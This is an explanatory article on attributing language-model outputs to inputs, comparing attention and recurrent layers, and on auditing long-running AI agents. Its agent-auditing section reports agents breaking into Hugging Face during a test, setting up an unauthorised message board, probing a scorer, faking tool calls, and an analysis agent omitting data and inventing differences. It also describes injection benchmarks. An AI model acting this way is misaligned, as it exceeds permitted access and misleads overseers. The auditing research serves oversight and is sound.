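To fit the coefficients, the researchers masked random tokens from attention in each of 2,000 training examples and measured how likely the model still was to produce the original response. They did this 32 times per example, then fitted the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens tracked the measured probabilities. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 runs of the model, but is done only once. Attributing a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run.

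AT2 was tested by removing random sets of tokens from new examples and computing the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. It did better than average attention and gradients on three transformers, and about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which needs at least 32 extra runs per example.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, adapted the idea to regions of an image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation was 0.72 with learned coefficients and 0.40 with average attention. AttnLRP reached 0.71 but took about a hundred times as long. Random scores reached 0.31, only slightly below average attention, presumably because they were all positive, so their sum still reflected how many regions remained.

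AT2 has two limits that more training would not remove. Its scores are additive, so they can't express interactions, such as the one between two statements of the same fact. Attention weights also reflect the whole predicted distribution, not just the sampled word. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to tokens relevant to both.

One could try the same approach with hidden attention. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 would need 98,304 coefficients, which is more than the number of runs used to train AT2. Mamba-2 has one map per head and would need fewer coefficients, so it looks like the better candidate.

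### FlashTrace: following credit through generated text

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends mostly on the reasoning, so a method that measures only direct influence attributes little of the answer to the prompt. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AttnLRP on Qwen3-8B. The top-ranked 10% of prompt tokens included 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered a retrieval question directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first.

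Their method, FlashTrace, works backwards in stages.

1. It adds up the vectors of all the answer's tokens and scores how much each earlier token contributes to the total, using ALTI's measure.
2. It takes the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights, forms a weighted sum of their vectors and attributes that sum to earlier tokens in the same way.
3. It adds the prompt's scores from both passes, after multiplying those from the second by the share of credit that the reasoning received in the first.

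Suppose the first pass gives 10% of the credit to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second gives 40% of the reasoning's credit to the prompt. The prompt's total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46.

FlashTrace is fast because it sums each token's contributions to all the answer tokens. Within a head, a token contributes the same vector to every answer token, multiplied by different weights, so the method can add the weights first and process the vector once. For a response of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while information-flow routes, applied token by token, took over 38 minutes. Adding the weights first would be riskier in Mamba, where a token's positive and negative weights could cancel.

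Pan and colleagues measured faithfulness with the deletion test used for DeltaTrace. The score is the area under the curve of the response's likelihood, so lower is better. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, FlashTrace scored 0.033 and the next best method 0.074. Its lead on mathematics problems was tiny, at 0.348 against 0.354. They also compared FlashTrace with tracing every reasoning token separately on another set of multi-step questions. The full trace scored 0.116 in 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace 0.128 in 0.72 seconds, which seems a reasonable loss of faithfulness for the speed.

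A few passes can still miss evidence that spreads through many weak links. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give the example of an officer's cap in a photograph. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches, and following the strongest path raised it to 51st. Summing over all paths through the generated words raised it to second. If W holds the direct scores between tokens and γ discounts longer paths, the sum is

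γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + ... = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

On one set of visual questions, their method scored 0.180 in a deletion test with image and text together, against 0.204 for FlashTrace, 0.222 for information-flow routes and 0.273 for rollout.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also trace credit along paths through earlier generated text, and report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies this idea to whole turns of a conversation between a model and its user or tools. With average attention or AT2, tracing each turn back through the turns before it improved recovery of the true links by 23 to 44 percentage points.

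This recursion doesn't require attention. *Tokengeist* also tested it with a scorer that reads no model internals, and on one dataset the share of true sources found rose from 39.8% to 76.5% with the recursion. The same recursion could work for a recurrent model, with each step using a method suited to that model's layers.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Information-flow routes were often the closest competitor to FlashTrace in Pan and colleagues' deletion tests, but they did worse than random in two of Jantsch and colleagues' tests. Among other differences, Jantsch and colleagues explained a single next token and replaced embeddings with zeros, while Pan and colleagues explained long responses.

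Studies can get conflicting results even with the same model and examples. In variable tracking, a prompt assigns variables to one another, and the model has to follow the chain. Pan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on four versions of this task and found an average of 66% of the relevant tokens with FlashTrace and 19% with information-flow routes. On the same examples, Liang and colleagues found 77% with FlashTrace and 79% with information-flow routes. They explained only the answer tokens and, on the two longest chains, selected more of the top-ranked text. The larger selection doesn't fully explain the difference, because information-flow routes also beat FlashTrace in their results on the two versions where both papers selected 10% of the text.

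An investigator should choose a method based on a test that matches their question, including which part of the output they need to explain, rather than on its average score in someone else's benchmark.

### Attention and recurrence, point by point

The table compares attention with the recurrent layers of Mamba.

| Question | Attention | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Can one remove a token after the model has read it? | Yes, by masking its cache entries, though later entries keep traces of it | Only partly: subtracting its write requires saved coefficients and doesn't restore what it erased |
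| What are the weights like? | Never negative, sum to one | Positive or negative, with no fixed sum |
| How many maps are there? | One per head: 1,152 with 32 layers of 36 heads | One per channel in Mamba-1, one per head in Mamba-2 |
| What does a simple decomposition hold fixed? | Attention weights and the divisors in normalisation | Transition, write and read coefficients, gates and any normalisation divisors |
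| How much memory does generation need? | More with every token | A fixed amount |
| How does a full token-to-token map grow? | With the square of the text's length | With the square of the text's length |
| Does one layer's map show influence through later tokens? | No | No |

The first row needs some care because transformers allow both complete and partial removal of a token. Complete removal requires masking the token from every later position at every layer and recomputing those positions, as AT2's training does. Deleting the token's entries from a finished cache is quicker but leaves whatever later tokens have already copied from it. A recurrent model can also process the text again without the token, but it doesn't offer the quick, partial method.

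A recurrent model's fixed-size state helps an investigator less than it helps someone generating text. A map of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs of positions, whether the model uses recurrence or attention. Efficient attention software never stores the whole map, so AT2 has to recompute the weights it needs from saved vectors. Unrolling a recurrence requires either saving the coefficients from every token or keeping the text and running the model again. Both records grow with the length of the text.

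Liang and colleagues avoid storing full maps in either kind of layer. DeltaTrace processes attention in small blocks and the recurrence in chunks of 64 tokens, so its extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The amount of arithmetic in attention layers still grows with the square of the length.

Attention and recurrent models both mix tokens from layer to layer, and in both, gates and normalisation make it harder to split a layer's output into one term per token. FlashTrace holds the normalisation divisor fixed, as Pitorro and Treviso do for Mamba-2. If the attention weights are also fixed, an attention layer's output splits exactly, whereas LaTIM's split of a Mamba block is only approximate.

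An attention cache keeps each entry unchanged, so a later query can retrieve an entry from 100,000 tokens ago even if no earlier query attended to it. A recurrent layer merges items into a shared state, where an item may fade or a later token may overwrite it before any query reads it. An investigator then has to establish whether the content was still there, as well as whether the model used it.

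### One deletion test on a transformer and a hybrid

Researchers have run causal tracing and knockout on both Mamba and transformers. Liang and colleagues provide the closest comparison for attribution scores. They ran FlashTrace and DeltaTrace on the transformer Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 13 tasks. The table shows the results for three of the tasks. Lower deletion scores are better.

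| Task and measure | FlashTrace, transformer | FlashTrace, hybrid | DeltaTrace, transformer | DeltaTrace, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, deletion | 0.033 | 0.215 | 0.028 | 0.147 |
| Mathematics, deletion | 0.349 | 0.378 | 0.232 | 0.264 |
| Two values of one key, deletion | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.060 | 0.080 |
| HotpotQA, all supporting facts found | 75.0% | 58.3% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Two values of one key, evidence found | 53.5% | 60.5% | 77.8% | 83.5% |

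FlashTrace's deletion score was worse on the hybrid in all 13 tasks, and DeltaTrace's was worse in 11 of them. However, DeltaTrace found more of the known evidence on the hybrid in all 11 tasks that had any, so the worse deletion scores don't necessarily mean that recurrent layers make attribution less faithful. The hybrid may simply be better at keeping its response likely after losing that evidence, for example by relying on the earlier words of the response, which the test leaves in place.

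The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recurrence. Pan and colleagues designed FlashTrace for transformers, so it may be at a disadvantage on the hybrid.

Neither model in this test is purely recurrent. The published scores for AT2 and FlashTrace come from models with attention, and those for LaTIM come from Mamba, so the scores don't show which architecture is easier to explain. Running the same deletions on Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, the pair that Sharma and colleagues used for causal tracing, would be a good way to compare the architectures.

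## Auditing agents that act over long periods

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, with software that carries out its tool calls and returns the results as text. A run can last for days. If the agent does something unexpected near the end, an auditor wants to know which earlier instruction, document or tool result led to it.

One action can have several explanations. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. Why an agent acted can also matter when nothing has visibly failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that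 answered a question about a late parcel by issuing a refund. The log contained no error, but the agent's stored memory included high ratings for past refunds.

### Which agents have recurrent layers

Many open models available to agent developers in late 2026 are hybrids, including Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron models. There is no public count of the agents that run on them. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly don't disclose their designs, so an outside auditor usually can't tell whether an agent built on one has a recurrent state.

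### Reading transcripts

Auditors now work mainly from transcripts, which record what the agent read and did and, where available, its written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an audit of these agents. Two staff members from METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

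There was far too much material to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search it, using about $400,000 in API credits, and checked selected passages by hand. The written reasoning suggested that the agents under investigation were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. To trace how these agents had influenced each other, the investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent.

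One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained faked tool calls, where the command in the transcript was not the one that ran. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests.

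After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not query it or rerun one of those agents with a message removed to see whether it would still have joined the attack. Written reasoning can suggest that a message mattered, but it may leave out something that influenced the model.

### Tracing an action to an earlier step

Qian and colleagues do use reruns. They reveal the log to the model one step at a time and measure how likely the model is to take the action after each step. The score of step i is

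g_i = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i−1)

If the action's log-probability rises from −12 to −4 when the model processes a tool result, that result scores 8. The method then scores each sentence in the highest-scoring steps by how much the action's probability falls when that sentence is removed and how probable the action is given that sentence alone.

In one test, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself. This explanation is convincing, but the researchers constructed all eight test cases, so the results illustrate the method more than they measure its accuracy.

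*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this step-by-step score on 1,349 runs with labelled causes. The score ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of them. The paper also tested leave-one-out, which removes one step from the full log and measures how much less likely the action becomes. Both methods were compared on runs from AgentDojo, a test environment that hides malicious instructions in tool results. The step-by-step score did better on actions that served the user's task, where it was right 62.1% of the time and leave-one-out 37.2%. Leave-one-out did better on unsafe actions, where it was right 60.2% of the time and the step-by-step score 35.1%.

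The first result may occur because later steps often reveal what the user asked for, so deleting the request itself changes little. For unsafe actions, the probability may rise most when the agent states its plan. If so, the step-by-step score would attribute the action to the plan instead of the malicious text that led to it.

The runs in this benchmark are short compared with the transcripts in METR's investigation. The longest has 97 steps. The labelled cause comes two to four steps before the action on average, and never more than 23 steps before it. The labels come from language models with human review, not from experiments on the agents.

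### Auditing without the agent's model

Liu and colleagues built a method for agents whose models can only be accessed through an API. A small open model reads the log and chooses between the action the agent took and an alternative without the detail in question, such as cancelling without that reservation number. The method computes how sensitive this choice is to each token in the log, and gives more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question. It combines the rankings from three small models, and a larger model decides when they disagree. On questions about GPT-4.1's actions, the method found the labelled source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best large model that read the log directly.

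One of the three small models, Qwen3.5-2B, has recurrent layers. The table shows the percentage of the time each model ranked the right source first, using this gradient method or leave-one-out.

| Small model | Recurrent layers | Gradient method | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | yes | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | no | 57.3 | 32.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | no | 53.5 | 34.3 |

The gradient method did worse than leave-one-out only on the hybrid. This fits the earlier finding that gradients through Mamba's coefficients are a poor guide to their influence, but these models differ in many other ways. The gradient method also did better on Qwen3.5-2B when the right source only had to be among the top five (83.8% against 67.9%).

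Liu and colleagues note that their method traces an action through the visible history, not through the acting model's computation. It can find a policy that justifies the cancellation, but if two documents justify it equally well, the method can't show which one the agent acted on.

Other researchers look for the step where a failed run went wrong. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRCA*, have a language model judge which steps introduced an error and which passed it on, then estimate, without rerunning the agent, which hypothetical repairs would have prevented the failure. The method found the exact step in 44.4% of 126 short runs. On 58 longer runs, it averaged 26.9% across five language models, and the more capable models were not clearly better. On a third set of 50 telecommunications runs, where each failure could have several causes, it found 36% of the labelled steps, and only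 about 20% of the steps it named were correct.

*AgentHallu* (2026) defines a faulty step by replacing it with a correct one and rerunning the agent from there. This gives direct causal evidence but requires a working copy of the model and its tools. If several steps are faulty, *AgentHallu* treats the earliest as the main source.

### Text that has left the context window

All these methods select steps from a log, which is enough only if the log includes everything that could still affect the model. An agent's context window, the amount of text its model can work with at once, eventually fills up, and the software then drops or summarises older text.

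When the software shortens an agent's context, it may restart the model on the remaining text, which rebuilds the recurrent state from that text alone. The dropped text can then affect the agent only through what the agent wrote or saved while that text was still in context. If the software instead deletes the old text and its cache entries but keeps the running state, the dropped text can still affect the agent directly through that state. A transcript of the current window is then an incomplete record of what can affect the agent, and an attribution method that divides all the credit among visible steps will assign some of it to the wrong steps.

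Something similar can happen in a transformer, but only over a limited distance, because later cache entries contain traces of deleted ones. Each attention layer can carry information across at most one window, and the information moves up a layer each time. With 32 layers and a window of 4,000 tokens, information can travel at most 128,000 tokens unless the model writes it out as text. A recurrent layer has no such limit, although decay and overwriting may remove the information much sooner.

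Afendulev and colleagues showed that hybrid models can follow an instruction from the recurrent state after the instruction's cache entries are gone, but in their test the question came right after the instruction. No one has shown that an instruction can still affect behavior through the state after 100,000 tokens of tool results. Many heads lose most of a write within a few dozen tokens.

Most of the other tracing experiments also used short prompts and small models. Lee and colleagues used long documents, but they compared the two routes and did not trace individual tokens.

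No published study seems to trace a recurrent state through a real agent run. The closest may be *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which uses probes on the residual stream just before each tool decision to predict whether the agent needs a tool. The probes don't show which earlier text the information came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists tracing causal effects across state updates as an open question for Mamba and RWKV.

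### Saving states for replay

An auditor can replay part of a run from a saved state and a log of every token. To replay from token 100,000, the auditor loads the state saved there and feeds the model the logged tokens that follow. This reproduces the later states, apart from small rounding differences. Because the tokens come from the log, no tools need to run, and the auditor can measure how likely the model was to take a logged action. For a hybrid model, the software must also save the KV cache and the last few inputs to each short convolution.

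The recurrent state is small enough to save often. In Qwen3.5-4B it contains 12.6 million numbers, so at two bytes per number, one saved state takes about 25 megabytes and 50 take 1.3 gigabytes. Software that keeps the state at four bytes per number needs twice as much space.

The cache grows to about 6.6 gigabytes after 200,000 tokens, but an auditor needs to save it only once because attention doesn't change old entries. If the software hasn't deleted anything, the cache at token 100,000 is the first half of the cache at token 200,000. The state, however, changes at every token, so the auditor can't recover an earlier state from the final one.

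Saved states could also reveal tampering with the token log. If someone removes a message after the run, replaying the log will produce a state that doesn't match the saved one. This works only if the agent can't alter the saved states. It also wouldn't catch the faked tool calls that METR found, because the model processed the same false output that appears in the transcript.

### Halving a 200,000-token run

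Saved states allow a search by repeated halving. The following example is an illustration, not an experiment anyone has reported.

An agent deletes a database at the end of a 200,000-token run. The software saved the model's memory (the state, the cache and the convolution inputs) every 4,000 tokens, dividing the run into 50 intervals. The auditor also has saved memories from a comparison run of the same length, on a similar task, in which the agent never considered deleting anything.

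At a chosen point, the auditor replaces the model's memory with the comparison run's and feeds the model the rest of the original log. If the deletion is still likely, its cause lies after the swap, and if the deletion becomes unlikely, the cause lies before it.

| Replay | Memory swapped at token | Deletion still likely? | Intervals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | no | 1–25 |
| 2 | 48,000 | yes | 13–25 |
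| 3 | 76,000 | no | 13–19 |
| 4 | 64,000 | yes | 17–19 |
| 5 | 72,000 | no | 17–18 |
| 6 | 68,000 | yes | 18 |

Six replays are enough for up to 64 intervals. Here they process 772,000 tokens in total, compared with 1.2 million if each replay started from the beginning. The auditor then reads 4,000 tokens instead of 200,000.

The same search works on a transformer with saved caches. In a hybrid model, the auditor can also swap only the recurrent state and keep the original cache, to test how much of the effect depends on the recurrent layers.

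A language model can also narrow down where an error is in a log just by reading the log and judging which half contains the error. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, this was not the strongest existing method on either the short or the long runs.

### Several causes and redundant routes

Halving always ends at one interval, even if the action had several causes. Suppose intervals 5 and 40 each contain an instruction to delete the database, and either one alone would have been enough. After a swap at token 100,000, the replayed log still includes interval 40, so the deletion remains likely. The search moves to the second half of the run and ends at interval 40, missing interval 5.

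If the agent needed information from both intervals, such as a password from interval 5 and an instruction from interval 40, the same swap removes the password and makes the deletion unlikely, so the search ends at interval 5 instead. When many intervals each make the deletion slightly more likely, the search stops wherever the probability crosses the auditor's threshold.

Two further replays can expose some of these errors. In the first, the auditor replaces only the interval that the search found. If the deletion remains likely, another cause was sufficient. In the second, the auditor inserts that interval alone into the comparison run. If the deletion doesn't become likely, it also required something else. Finding that missing cause is harder, because the auditor may have to test pairs of intervals, and 50 intervals form 1,225 pairs.

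A similar problem arises in a hybrid model when the state and the cache both carry the instruction. Swapping either one alone may then change nothing, as in the knockout experiments.

Information can also reach a later action through the agent's own words. If the agent wrote "next, delete the old database" in interval 30, that sentence stays in the replayed log after every earlier swap, so the search ends at interval 30. The sentence is a real cause, but the auditor still needs to know why the agent wrote it. To find out, the auditor must run a second search with the sentence as the action to explain, much as FlashTrace follows credit back through generated text.

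A swap can also make the deletion less likely simply because the new memory doesn't fit the log. For example, the comparison run may never have mentioned the files that the agent later discusses. To check for this, the auditor can measure how well the model still predicts the ordinary parts of the log after the swap.

Finally, the cause may lie in another agent's run. In the Hugging Face attack, agents received requests and assignments through the message board. By halving one agent's run, an auditor could find the message that prompted it to join the attack, but would need the sender's log and saved states to find out why the sender wrote it.
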